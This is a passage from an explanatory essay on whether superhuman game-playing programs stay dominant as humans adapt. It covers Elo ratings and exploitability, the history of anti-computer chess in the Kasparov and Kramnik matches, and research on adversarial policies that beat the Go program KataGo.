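# Whether superhuman game-playing AI stays dominant after human opponents adapt

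## What counts as dominance, and what counts as adapting to it

Computer programs have overtaken the best human players at many competitive games. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, by four games to one in 2016. Other programs later beat leading players at poker and Stratego, in which players hide cards or pieces from each other, and beat professionals at the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 under restrictions. Accounts of these events mostly stop at the match, but people keep playing afterwards. They study the machine's games, practise against it where they can and look for its weaknesses, and over the following months or years its lead either holds or shrinks.

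To tell which of these happened, we need to know what the lead was to begin with, and "superhuman" can mean two things. Average-case strength is how well a program scores against people who are simply trying to play well, while worst-case strength is how well it holds up against someone who prepares only to beat that program. "Superhuman" here means only that a program's average-case strength exceeds that of the best human players. Such a program can still have poor worst-case strength. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker that lost to human amateurs but won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest Go program then open to the public.

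### How large is a lead?

The usual yardstick for average-case strength is the Elo rating, a number that rises when a player does better than expected and falls when the player does worse. Only differences between ratings matter. If one player stands d points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player with a lead of 400 rating points has an expected score of 1/1.1, or about 0.91, which is ten points out of every eleven games. With a lead of 800, the expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99, and the weaker player can expect one point in 101 games. Each further 400 rating points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten.

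Programs called "superhuman" fall at very different points on this scale. Wang and colleagues rated KataGo, at a moderate search setting, at about 4,500 when the top human was at 3,845. A gap of 655 points means an expected score of nearly 0.98. The lead is smaller in Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players capture territory on a partly hidden map. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that a program beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. By the same formula, those scores imply leads of roughly 180 and 100 points. These are real advantages, but a human who improved by 200 points would erase them, while the same improvement would still leave KataGo about 455 points ahead.

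The KataGo figure was inferred rather than measured in a match. The inference starts with another program, ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. Wang and colleagues assumed from this that ELF would win at least 90% of games against the best human, though they point out that 20 straight wins are statistically compatible with a true win rate of about 83%. They then used games between programs and extrapolations over search settings to get from ELF to KataGo. Each step assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

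Elo also assumes that strengths add up, so that the gap between A and C equals the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, show how this can fail with three players. The first beats each of the others 55% of the time, and the second beats the third 95% of the time. Elo ranks the second player above the first, even though the first is favored against both opponents, because beating a weak opponent so often earns so many points. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) calls ratings entirely uninformative in a non-transitive game such as rock-paper-scissors. Most real games are somewhere between fully transitive and fully non-transitive. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, picture them as an upright top, with height for overall strength and width for the number of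 cycles among strategies of similar strength. A rating measures only the height, so it doesn't help find the particular opponent, possibly a weak one, who happens to beat the program.

### The opponent who prepares for one program

Game theory has exact terms for that opponent. A best response is the strategy that scores highest against one fixed opposing strategy. Exploitability is how much the best response gains compared with what a perfect strategy would concede. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write the shortfall of a strategy π as

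δ(π) = v* − v(π, b(π))

where v* is the value of the game under perfect play on both sides, b(π) is the best response to π, and v(π, b(π)) is what π scores against it.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors bot throws rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, and each round scores 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. An opponent who always throws paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.1 points a round. Always throwing rock breaks even, and always throwing scissors loses an average of 0.1. Mixing the three throws only averages these results, so always throwing paper is a best response. No opponent could gain on average against an even random mix, so the bot's exploitability is 0.1 points a round.

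Against a careless player, the same bot gains an average of 0.1 times the difference between how often that player throws scissors and how often they throw paper. If such players throw scissors more than paper overall, the bot can keep a winning record against them for years while still losing an average of 0.1 a game to anyone who always throws paper. An exploit only has to work against its target, so always throwing paper counts as one even though it loses a full point every round to constant scissors. Real bots have had much bigger weaknesses. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes programming contests that included a bot throwing scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each, which loses an average of 0.4 a game to constant rock.

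Finding an exact best response means going through the whole tree of possible play, which is barely feasible for the simplest two-player form of Texas hold'em, with around 10^14 decision points, and hopeless for Go, with around 10^170. Researchers can instead hold the program fixed. Its replies then become part of the environment, the contest becomes a one-player problem, and ordinary trial-and-error training can search for a strategy that wins. Any winning strategy it finds gives a lower bound on the program's exploitability, but a search that finds none is much weaker evidence that the program is hard to exploit. Timbers and colleagues trained an exploiter against successive versions of a chess program, and it beat the version saved after 50,000 training steps but none saved after 100,000 or more. They suspect it failed against the later versions because it never won a game it could learn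 from.

Exploitability also works poorly as a measure for games like chess, where the only results are a win, a draw or a loss. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program with a single losing line and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable, though the first is clearly stronger. The two differ in how hard the exploit is to find, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) base their definitions of robustness on that difficulty in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They ask whether an opponent can make the program commit game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, how much computing it takes to train an attacker that beats it, and whether extra thinking time during the game lets the program escape the attack.

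### Where the strength comes from

Most of the recent programs learned by self-play, playing against copies or earlier versions of themselves. In the Generals.io program, for example, a neural network starts with random settings and plays both sides. The winner receives +1 and the loser −1, training makes moves that turned out better than expected more likely, and the updated network plays the next batch of games. At first neither side could find the enemy base, so Straka and colleagues placed the two bases a few steps apart and widened the distance as play improved. Other systems draw opponents from a pool; *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main designs. In an idealised form, self-play converges on an equilibrium strategy, which guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent. Actual training runs don't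 guarantee this. They tend to remove weaknesses that are easy to stumble upon, because the copy stumbles upon them too, but weaknesses against a style of play the copy never tries can remain. Tseng and colleagues suspect that facing only an opponent of identical strength and reasoning discourages exploration in this way.

The other source of strength is search, which means looking ahead during the game through possible moves and replies before choosing one. In KataGo, the network supplies a probability for each next move and an estimate of who is winning. From the current position, the program follows a line of play, preferring moves that have evaluated well so far, with a bonus for moves to which the network gives a high probability and which the search has seldom tried. When the line reaches a position not yet in the search tree, the program evaluates it and adds it. Each pass is called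 a playout, or visit, and after a set number of them the program usually plays the move it has examined most. Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network of 2022 plays like a weak professional without search, at about 2,740 Elo, and reaches roughly 3,060 with eight playouts a move and 4,500 with 512. A win over KataGo therefore means little unless one knows how many playouts it used. Search also relies on the network's evaluations, so if the network evaluates a whole type of position wrongly, additional playouts may repeat the error until one of them looks far enough ahead to correct it.

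### Ways of adapting

Adaptation means any change in how humans play that comes from studying a particular machine, practising against it or searching it for weaknesses. The mildest kind is general study, in which people replay the machine's games and borrow its ideas. Human Go improved after AlphaGo, according to research cited in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). This kind of study makes a player stronger against everybody, so it narrows the gap to the machine without targeting a particular weakness.

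Repeated practice against a copy is a more targeted form of adaptation, and laboratory rock-paper-scissors shows it clearly. Sundvall and Dyson (2022), in *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, had people play computer opponents, some beatable and some not. Participants learned the winning rule against the beatable ones, even where it conflicted with the common habit of repeating a choice that has just won. When the opponent was unbeatable, they drifted towards random play, which is about the best anyone can do. Practice therefore helps when the opponent has a weakness that a person can notice within the games available.

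People can also use a computer to search for weaknesses. An adversarial policy is a program trained only to beat one victim program, and it can play far more games than a human will in a lifetime. This still counts as human adaptation if people can then learn the trick and use it unaided. Otherwise, it is evidence only about the machine's worst-case strength.

How much people gain by adapting depends heavily on whether the opponent is frozen, meaning that it does not change while they learn to beat it. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) describes rock-paper-scissors experiments in which 218 people each played 300 rounds against one of seven bots that followed a fixed pattern 90% of the time. A companion experiment used bots that tracked the player's habits and exploited them. *Internal-state criticality in Bayesian-inverse-Bayesian inference* (2026) pools 451 of these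 games and finds that the more beatable the bot, the longer people kept making the same kind of move from round to round. Players can stick with whatever works against a frozen bot, but doing so is a mistake against one that keeps learning.

The number of tries matters too, though more is not always better. In *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026), a computer procedure takes over the human's side of recorded games against one of the learning bots from round 101 and looks for a strategy that reaches a set target. It picked correctly in 8.81% of replays when given 80 more rounds, but in only 1.55% when given 200. With the larger budget, it spent 32 rounds on its first screening instead of 2, and by then the bot had learned what the procedure was doing. The experiment shows that long practice is an advantage mainly against a frozen opponent, but it is weak evidence of how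 well people would fare, because both success rates are low and no human chose the moves.

The remaining condition is access to the program. A professional who plays a program for only five games has little chance to study it. Anyone can download KataGo and use it to analyze any position at any time, and Wang and colleagues note that humans on a public Go server can play a bot repeatedly and adjust while the bot stays the same. KataGo's developers can change it between versions, and since December 2022 they have included positions from a known attack in its training, so a result against one version may not hold against the next.

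### Three measurements

The ordinary test is **results on even terms**, where both sides have the same rules and starting position and the opponents are trying to play well. The best of these results cover a long period, so that opponents have time to learn. The Generals.io program ranked first in all ten weekly standings over two months on a public ladder. It won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games, and 70% of those against the stronger players. One of the two top humans played it 256 times. But when the gap is wide, human improvement is hard to see in even-terms results. If study cuts a machine's lead from 800 rating points to 600, the human's expected score rises from about 1 in 100 to about 3 in 100, and a five-game match would almost certainly still end 5–0.

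**Results of targeted exploits** measure worst-case strength, meaning how often a prepared opponent beats a named version of the program at a stated search setting. The win rate should be reported with the number of games played or the amount of computing used to prepare, and with whether a human can execute the exploit without help.

**The handicap needed for an even match** can show changes in the gap between humans and AI that results on even terms miss. The weaker side receives extra material, stones or time until the score comes out level, and the required handicap should fall if human study is closing the gap. The Korean journalist 권 (2026), in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다*, reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) estimated that the head start was worth about 17 points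 on the board. The stones were only part of the handicap, because Shin also had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating while he thought.

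## Chess: why play aimed at computers stopped working

Chess has the longest record of players preparing specifically to beat machines. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, the best players and the best programs were close enough in strength for that preparation to matter. Players used a method called anti-computer chess, in which they steered the game towards positions that programs of the time handled badly because of how they chose their moves.

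### How a classical engine chooses a move

A chess program, or engine, like Deep Blue has an evaluation function that turns a position into a number. The function adds up the values of each side's pieces (traditionally 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen) and adjusts the total for features such as an exposed king or weak pawns. The engine also searches by looking ahead some number of plies (a ply is one move by one side), evaluating the positions it reaches and working backwards, taking the highest number when White is to move and the lowest when Black is.

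With about 30 legal moves in a position, eight plies lead to 30^8, or about 656 billion, positions. Alpha-beta search finds the same move with far less work. Suppose the engine, playing White, has found that one move is worth at least +0.3, or three-tenths of a pawn. It turns to a second move and finds that Black has a reply worth −1. The second move can't be worth more than −1, so the engine drops it without examining Black's other replies. If the engine always tries the best moves first, the eight-ply search shrinks to about 1.6 million positions. At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue's speed in 1997, the full search would take 55 minutes and the pruned one less than a hundredth of a second.

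The search still has to stop somewhere. If a threat takes effect at the eleventh ply and the search ends at the tenth, the threat does not affect the engine's choice. Hans Berliner named this the horizon effect in 1973. A pointless check or a pawn sacrifice can make the problem worse by pushing the loss past the last ply, so that the engine scores the position as though it had avoided the loss. Programmers reduced the problem by extending the search wherever captures were pending, but that helps little against a slow plan with no captures for fifteen moves.

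### Playing beyond the horizon

In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, Kasparov described the standard strategy for playing against computers as he understood it in 1997. The human avoids early confrontation, plays slowly, provokes the computer into positional mistakes, and then makes no tactical mistakes at the climax. Closed positions, in which the pawns block each other, suit this strategy well because there are few captures, plans take many moves to produce results, and a search may find hardly any difference between quiet moves.

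The extreme case is a fortress, a defensive set-up that the other side cannot break however much extra material it has. An evaluation function that counts pieces will score the position as much better for the attacker, and searching deeper doesn't correct the score, since nothing changes from one move to the next. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, but the search would have to look 100 plies ahead to find it.

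Players also left known opening theory early. Engines take their first moves from a stored library, the opening book, and an unusual move makes them calculate at a stage when the important consequences are distant. This worked for Kasparov against Deep Blue in 1996. He recounted in *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* that he slightly changed the move order of a familiar opening, and the machine could not find a good plan. In other events the tactic often failed, partly because moves that nobody plays are usually slightly worse.

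Specialists in playing against computers did well at first. David Levy, an international master known for beating programs, won 4–0 in 1984 against Cray Blitz, then the world computer champion, but lost 0–4 in 1989 to Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor. The Aegon tournaments in The Hague, which paired equal numbers of people and programs each year from 1986 to 1997, provide a broader record. Humans took 58% of the points in 1992, exactly half in 1994, 46% in 1996 and just under 50% in 1997. Both fields grew stronger over the years, so these percentages don't isolate the effect of preparation. Yasser Seirawan still won all six of his games in 1996, and Yona Kosashvili did the same in 1997.

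### Kasparov and Deep Blue

Matches against the best players test the method harder, because their losses are hard to blame on a lack of chess skill. These are the main matches played on even terms.

| Date | Players | Score, human first | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1996 | Kasparov and Deep Blue | 4–2 | Six games at tournament speed |
| May 1997 | Kasparov and Deep Blue | 2.5–3.5 | Six games; IBM could alter the program between games |
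| October 2002 | Kramnik and Deep Fritz | 4–4 | Eight games; frozen program, which Kramnik had for months |
| Early 2003 | Kasparov and Deep Junior | 3–3 | Six games at tournament speed |
| November 2003 | Kasparov and X3D Fritz | 2–2 | Four games on a virtual board, with 3D glasses |
| 2005 | Adams and Hydra | 0.5–5.5 | Six games; custom machine with 64 processors |
| Late 2006 | Kramnik and Deep Fritz | 2–4 | Six games; Kramnik had a copy, but not the final opening book |
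| September 2008 | Milov and Rybka | 0.5–1.5 | Two games, Milov with White in both |

Deep Blue won the first game of its 1996 match against Kasparov with a pawn sacrifice that struck him as human intuition. He later learned that the computer had calculated six moves ahead, to the point where it won the pawn back. Kasparov wrote that he spent the last five games denying the computer any concrete goal to calculate towards, which left its play aimless, and that he could adjust to its priorities while it could not adjust to his. He won three of those games and drew two.

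IBM spent the following year working on this weakness. Schaeffer and Plaat, in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, report that the company hired a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, to work full-time on testing the program and developing its chess knowledge, brought in other grandmasters to play it, and doubled its speed. They judged that the largest gains were in the evaluation function, which the team had tuned for positions that computers were known to play badly. The small gain in search depth from faster hardware supports their judgment. Even with ideal pruning, each extra ply multiplies the work by about 5.5, so doubling the speed adds less than half a ply.

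Kasparov knew much less about his opponent. He complained that he could not see Deep Blue's recent games, whereas IBM could study hundreds of his. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that he had prepared for something much like a commercial program. Anti-computer play worked in the first game. He gave up a rook for a lesser piece and a pawn, and won without moving any piece past the middle of the board. Sadler, in *Deep Blue rediscovered*, quotes his explanation that he was playing more passively than he liked to keep the machine's tactical ability from deciding the game.

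Kasparov chose a closed opening again in the second game, and Deep Blue outplayed him in it. At the critical moment, the machine spent about 15 minutes on a move instead of its usual three. Its first choice won material, but the search showed that Kasparov would get good play in return, so it switched to a quieter move that kept the gains without allowing that. Kasparov later resigned in a position he could have drawn by perpetual check. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, the drawing line ran just beyond Deep Blue's search depth, an example of the horizon effect, and Kasparov missed it too.

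Kasparov drew the next three games, then lost the last in 19 moves after a bad seventh move. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, suggested that Kasparov chose the move deliberately because the programs he knew could not play the refutation properly. Schaeffer and Plaat think he mixed up the order of two moves. If Hsu is right, Kasparov lost the decisive game of the match by using an outdated anti-computer trick. Schaeffer and Plaat also denied that the result showed Deep Blue was the stronger player, since Kasparov had wasted several good positions and two equal players could easily finish six games one point apart by chance.

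### Good positions, drawn matches

The fairest test of human preparation came in 2002, when Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken the world title from Kasparov, played Deep Fritz, a commercial program that searched about three million positions a second. Its makers froze the code in advance and gave him a copy to practice against for several months. If a game went past move 56, he could adjourn overnight and analyze with his own copy of Fritz. Kramnik won games two and three by building advantages slowly, and ChessBase, the company that makes Fritz, said his 3–1 lead after four games looked like the start of an annihilation.

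He blundered badly in game five. In game six he abandoned the slow approach, sacrificed a piece for an attack, and resigned when Fritz defended, although later analysis suggests the final position was a draw. In game seven he again reached what ChessBase (2002) called a typical anti-computer position, but he could not win from it and ended up defending. The match finished 4–4.

Kasparov's two matches in 2003 went the same way. ChessBase's *deep junior strikes back* describes his third game against Deep Junior. He had an apparently winning position after a dozen moves, but lost it through one oversight with ten minutes on his clock. He said afterwards that he had dominated all three games so far, yet he had scored only 1.5 points. Junior could also do more than grab material. FIDE's *Surprise Draw Ends Man vs Machine Match 3:3* gives the moves of game five, in which Junior sacrificed a bishop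 on move ten, leading Kasparov to settle for a draw by repetition.

When Kasparov played X3D Fritz that November, the program's team prepared for him too. In the second game, they chose a line that kept the queens on the board, which makes calculation harder for a human. Kasparov still got the closed position he wanted but lost because of a blunder, according to ChessBase's *X3D Fritz wins game two after Kasparov blackout*.

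Game three is probably the clearest success of anti-computer chess at this level. Kasparov locked the pawns on move six. Mueller (2003), a grandmaster annotating the game, thought Fritz's reply on move seven might already be the losing mistake, because it completed the blockade. On move nine Kasparov declined a capture that, according to Mueller, would have let Fritz back into a tactical fight. Fritz moved a bishop from e7 to d6 and back, and The Washington Times (2003) observed that few human players of any strength would have failed as it did.

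The three matches ended 9–9 overall, with four wins for each side and ten draws. Kramnik and Kasparov's losses had little to do with the type of position. Their method required the engine to misjudge the position and the human to play for hours without a serious tactical error, and they kept failing to meet the second requirement. The statistician Jeff Sonas, whose work ChessBase (2003) summarized that month, found that aggressive players did worse against computers and advised people to change their style. Kramnik's sixth game fits this finding, though a comparison between players can't establish that an aggressive player would do better by playing cautiously.

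### The last wins

The even period ended abruptly in 2005, when Michael Adams, ranked seventh in the world, lost five games to Hydra and drew one. A 2.5–3.5 result is weak evidence of who is stronger, but 0.5–5.5 is hard to explain by luck. If two equal players draw 60% of their games, a six-game score typically differs from 3–3 by about three-quarters of a point, and Adams finished 2.5 points below even. Some commentators blamed him for preparing less than Kasparov and Kramnik had.

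In November 2005, three former FIDE world champions played Hydra, Junior and Fritz in a team event in Bilbao. The machines won 8–4. Ruslan Ponomariov's win against Fritz on 21 November is still the last known human win over a leading engine without a handicap under normal tournament conditions.

Kramnik lost to Deep Fritz a year later even though he had time to prepare, having received a copy of the new version about six weeks before the match. For five games he steered for the slow positions that had served him in 2002, but they no longer produced wins. He drew the first game, though some commentators thought he missed a win. In the second he overlooked a checkmate in one move from an even position, a blunder that a club player might have avoided. Three more draws left him needing a win, so in the last game he chose a sharp opening and lost. FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik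 vs. Deep Fritz* (2006) gives the final score as 4–2 to the machine.

Fast games had long favored machines. When Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, lost 3–5 to the program Rebel in 1998, he won the part of the match played at the slower tournament speed. Oddly, the most famous late success for anti-computer chess came in a game with three minutes a side. In 2008 the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, the top engine of the day, in 271 moves.

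Copeland describes in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* how Nakamura beat Rybka. Nakamura let Rybka gain space until the pawns were completely blocked, then gave up both rooks for lesser pieces. Rybka now evaluated its material advantage as winning and a draw as worse, so it pushed a pawn to avoid a draw as the fifty-move limit approached. The push opened the position in Nakamura's favor. Rybka had also averaged less than 0.7 seconds a move, which left little time to search deeply enough to find the problem.

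Players could do this because they could practise against an engine that didn't change. Copeland remembers masters on the same server finding ways to beat the engine by trial and error while it repeated its mistakes from earlier games. Mackenzie (2008), in *More on computers and humans*, relays a reader's account of Nakamura exploiting the same flaw more modestly, by sacrificing material for a blockade, drawing under the fifty-move rule and gaining rating points from a computer rated 300 above him. The flaw was less useful at tournament speed. Vadim Milov, ranked 28th in the world, drew one and lost one of his two even games with Rybka that September. ChessBase's *the milov vs rybka handicap match* reports a disaster for Rybka in a closed position, but in a game that Milov started a pawn up.

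### Why the weak points disappeared

Play aimed at computers stopped working partly because hardware got faster, but also because programmers found more efficient ways to search. In 2009 a phone running Pocket Fritz 4 won a minor international tournament with nine wins and a draw, a performance rating of 2898, while searching fewer than 20,000 positions a second. Deep Blue had searched 10,000 times as many. A modern engine searches the few most promising moves to full depth and the rest less deeply, then searches any of the others again if it scores better than expected. This lets the engine follow the important lines much further while examining the same number of positions, so its search may now reach plans that were once too long for it.

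Developers also improved evaluation, at first by hand. A wrong number in the evaluation function is easy to correct once someone has demonstrated the weakness, and before the Milov match Rybka's team lowered the value the engine placed on a rook relative to a bishop or knight. This made it hard for humans to adapt, because developers learned what to fix from every public win over their engine and could test a fix over thousands of games before a grandmaster had played a dozen.

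Neural networks then removed much of the need to describe positional play by hand. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned its evaluations from self-play in 2017, and in 2020 the developers of Stockfish, the leading open-source engine, added a small network to their alpha-beta search. They trained it to predict the scores a deeper search had given to millions of positions, so each evaluation carries some information from beyond the point where the search stops. Engines became better than people at the slow maneuvering that human players had once relied on against them.

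The strongest engines are now rated around 3,600 or a little above, depending on the list. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014. With a rating gap of about 720, the human would be expected to score roughly 1.6 points in 100 games. That figure is an extrapolation, because engines are rated on games against other engines and people on games against people, with hardly any serious games between the two. It could be off by a good deal and the engine would still win a match.

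### What engines still misjudge

Fortresses remain the best-known weakness of chess engines. In 2017 an institute founded by the physicist Roger Penrose publicized a position in which White has a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks, three bishops and several pawns. Black's heavy pieces are trapped, and White can draw by moving the king back and forth, yet engines of the time gave Black an overwhelming advantage. Stockfish now shrinks its evaluation as moves pass without a capture or a pawn move. This makes it less likely to treat a drawn position as won, but it is a general correction and doesn't identify fortresses.

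Such a position is harder to reach from the opening than to set up on an empty board, because the engine has to play moves that help close the game, and its search has many chances to find something better. A fortress also earns only a draw unless the engine damages its own position to avoid one, as Rybka did. Attacks found by computer have not yet produced a practical alternative. The chess exploiter that Timbers and colleagues trained beat only an early version of its target, and there is no known chess equivalent of the KataGo attack that a person could learn and use against a top engine in a real game.

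### Human-plus-engine teams

Kasparov responded to the machines partly by playing with their help. In 1998 he played a match against Veselin Topalov in which each man could consult an engine during the game. The match ended 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. Kasparov (2010) wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the result was closer because the engines had cancelled his advantage in calculation.

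For a while, people and computers working together were stronger than either alone. A 2005 online tournament allowed any mixture of the two. According to Kasparov, Hydra, which beat Adams decisively the same year, was no match there for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Two American amateurs running three computers won, and Kasparov credited their skill in directing the machines' analysis. The humans supplied strategic judgment, which anti-computer players had also relied on, and it became less valuable as engines acquired it.

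*Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* describes a later game in which a grandmaster played Stockfish with help from Rybka, a weaker engine. The grandmaster recalls misjudging a position, starting to panic, and blindly following Rybka's top suggestion instead of seeking counterplay in the center. One game with a weaker engine as partner is weak evidence, but it illustrates how hard it is for a person to improve on a strong engine's play, since overruling the engine is now usually a mistake and always following it adds nothing. Human-engine teams now compete mainly in correspondence chess, where players may use engines and take days over a move. Nearly every game in recent correspondence world championship finals has been a draw, so there are very few decisive games from which to judge how much the human still contributes.

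## Go: a rare losing pattern that people can learn to use

Go programs went from amateur strength to beating the best humans within a few years, so players had no long period of evenly matched games in which to develop a method like anti-computer chess. In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes this as the first match between a program and a professional. The program played Lee Sedol five months later.

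### The matches on even terms

Lee tried to find a weakness during the match, but he lost the first three games. Each side had two hours a game plus overtime. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) quotes commentators who thought that Lee chose difficult moves in the first game to unsettle the program, played safe in the second, and returned to his own style in the third.

In game four, AlphaGo held a strong position until Lee's move 78, which commentators called brilliant. AlphaGo replied with a mistake, and 9to5Google's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind's AlphaGo* reports that its evaluation did not reflect the mistake until about move 87. Lee won after 180 moves. In American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016), the professional Song Taegon said that Lee could now read AlphaGo better and predicted a much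 closer fifth game. The fifth game was close, but Lee lost after 280 moves. One win in five games is weak evidence that he had learned how to beat AlphaGo. By June, DeepMind had corrected the error, and AlphaGo answered move 78 accurately.

At the end of 2016, an anonymous player called Master, later confirmed to be AlphaGo, began beating top professionals on two Asian Go servers. The European Go Federation's *Mysterious Tygem user Master(P) turns out to be AlphaGo* counts 60 straight wins, against opponents including Park Junghwan and Ke Jie, the top players of Korea and China. Scientific American mentions some doubt about the result of one game. In the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo confirmed as Master/Magister* (2017), Hassabis described the games as unofficial and played at fast time controls. Fast games favor machines, as they did in chess, so the streak probably exaggerates AlphaGo's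 advantage over the professionals.

Ke Jie played AlphaGo again in May 2017, in a formal three-game match, and lost 0–3. He had clearly been studying it. *AlphaGo's next move* (Hassabis and Silver, 2017) describes how he opened the first game by taking a corner point that few humans chose but AlphaGo favored. He lost that game by half a point, the smallest possible margin. This doesn't show that he came close to winning, because AlphaGo played to maximize its chance of winning, not its lead.

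These were AlphaGo's last games, Hong Kong Free Press (2017) reported, and nobody outside DeepMind ever had a copy to practice against. Later programs were available for anyone to download, above all KataGo, which David Wu introduced in 2019. Professionals and amateurs have since used it to practice and to analyze their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaws they found in KataGo before they published their attack in 2022.

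### The rules, and how KataGo searches

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When a player fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is alive, meaning the opponent can never capture it, because filling one eye still leaves the other. If two groups have each other trapped and neither has two eyes, they are in a capturing race, which the group with more liberties usually wins. The game ends after two passes in a row. Each player then counts the points they occupy or surround, and White gets a few extra points for moving second.

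KataGo's way of looking ahead is called Monte Carlo tree search. At each of its own turns in the search tree, it follows the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · p(c) · √N / (1 + n(c))

where V(c) is the average evaluation of the positions searched after c, p(c) is the probability the network gives to c, N is the number of positions searched from this point so far, n(c) is the number of those that came after c, and α sets how much the search explores. At the opponent's turns it applies the same rule from the opponent's side.

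The second term, the bonus for moves the search has seldom tried, grows slowly. Suppose α is 1 and evaluations run from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If the network gives a move a probability of 1 in 10,000, the bonus is only 0.01 after 10,000 playouts and 0.1 after a million. Google put the chance of anyone playing Lee's move 78 at 1 in 10,000. If that figure came from the network that guided AlphaGo's search, the program had probably examined the move very little before Lee played it.

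The search also supplies training targets for the network, which learns through self-play to predict which moves the search will select and which side will win. As the network improves, so does the search, which then gives the network better targets. But if both copies evaluate a certain kind of group as safe, neither will attack it, and the group's survival will appear to confirm the evaluation.

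### Training an opponent for one program

Wang and colleagues adapted KataGo's training method to search for errors of this kind. Their adversary plays its training games against a frozen KataGo instead of against itself. Its network is much smaller than KataGo's and starts with random settings. The network learns only from the adversary's turns, because the aim is to beat KataGo, not to copy it.

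They also had to change the search, because ordinary tree search would assume that KataGo replies as the adversary would in its place. At KataGo's turns in the tree, the modified search instead feeds the position to KataGo's own network and draws a reply from the probabilities it returns. This models KataGo almost exactly when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates it when it looks ahead. A more accurate variant runs KataGo's full search at each of those turns, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses, so the team used it mostly for tests. The attacker needs to be able to run KataGo on any position, as anyone who has downloaded it can, but doesn't need to inspect the numbers inside the network.

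An untrained network would lose every game to full-strength KataGo and learn little. The adversary therefore began training against an early, weak version. Each time it was winning more than half its games, the team replaced that version with a later one. After reaching the strongest network, they raised KataGo's search in steps from one visit per move to 131,072.

Training KataGo took the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on one V100, a data-center graphics processor. The adversary that produced the main result took 2,223 days, or 14% as much, and a version trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute already won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The main adversary played about a million training games, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 270 years.

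### The passing attack

The first successful adversary was trained with only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secured one corner, let KataGo take the rest of the board, scattered a few stones inside KataGo's area and passed. KataGo appeared to be far ahead and also passed, which ended the game.

Two human players would agree at this point that the scattered stones were dead and remove them before counting. The computer rules used in these games remove only stones that could never survive, even if the opponent stopped defending, so the scattered stones stayed on the board. An empty area that touches both colors counts for neither side, so KataGo scored almost nothing for its huge territory, while the adversary scored its whole corner. In 250 games without search, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its network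 predicted a win by about 135 points on average, but it lost by about 86 one move later.

Some Go players objected that this was a scoring technicality. Tony Wang, one of the researchers, replied that KataGo had trained under the same rules and could recognize that passing would lose, but did not look far enough ahead when given little search. He was right that this was a real error by KataGo's own standards, but it was a minor one, because modest search prevents it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues first reported a win rate above 80% against a nearly superhuman KataGo. When they repeated the tests in settings closer to real matches, the attack stopped working by 32 visits a move.

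The flaw was also easy to patch. The team stopped KataGo from passing while a pass might still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. They then trained a new adversary against the patched version, and this one found a much more serious flaw.

### Capturing the ring

The second attack targets a large group of KataGo's stones that forms a closed ring. In a typical game described by Wang and colleagues, the adversary plays White against KataGo with 1,600 visits a move. The adversary opens so badly that KataGo's estimate of its winning chances passes 90% before move 10. From move 20, the adversary builds a small square group in one quarter of the board. This group is dead by normal standards, but it serves as bait. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring.

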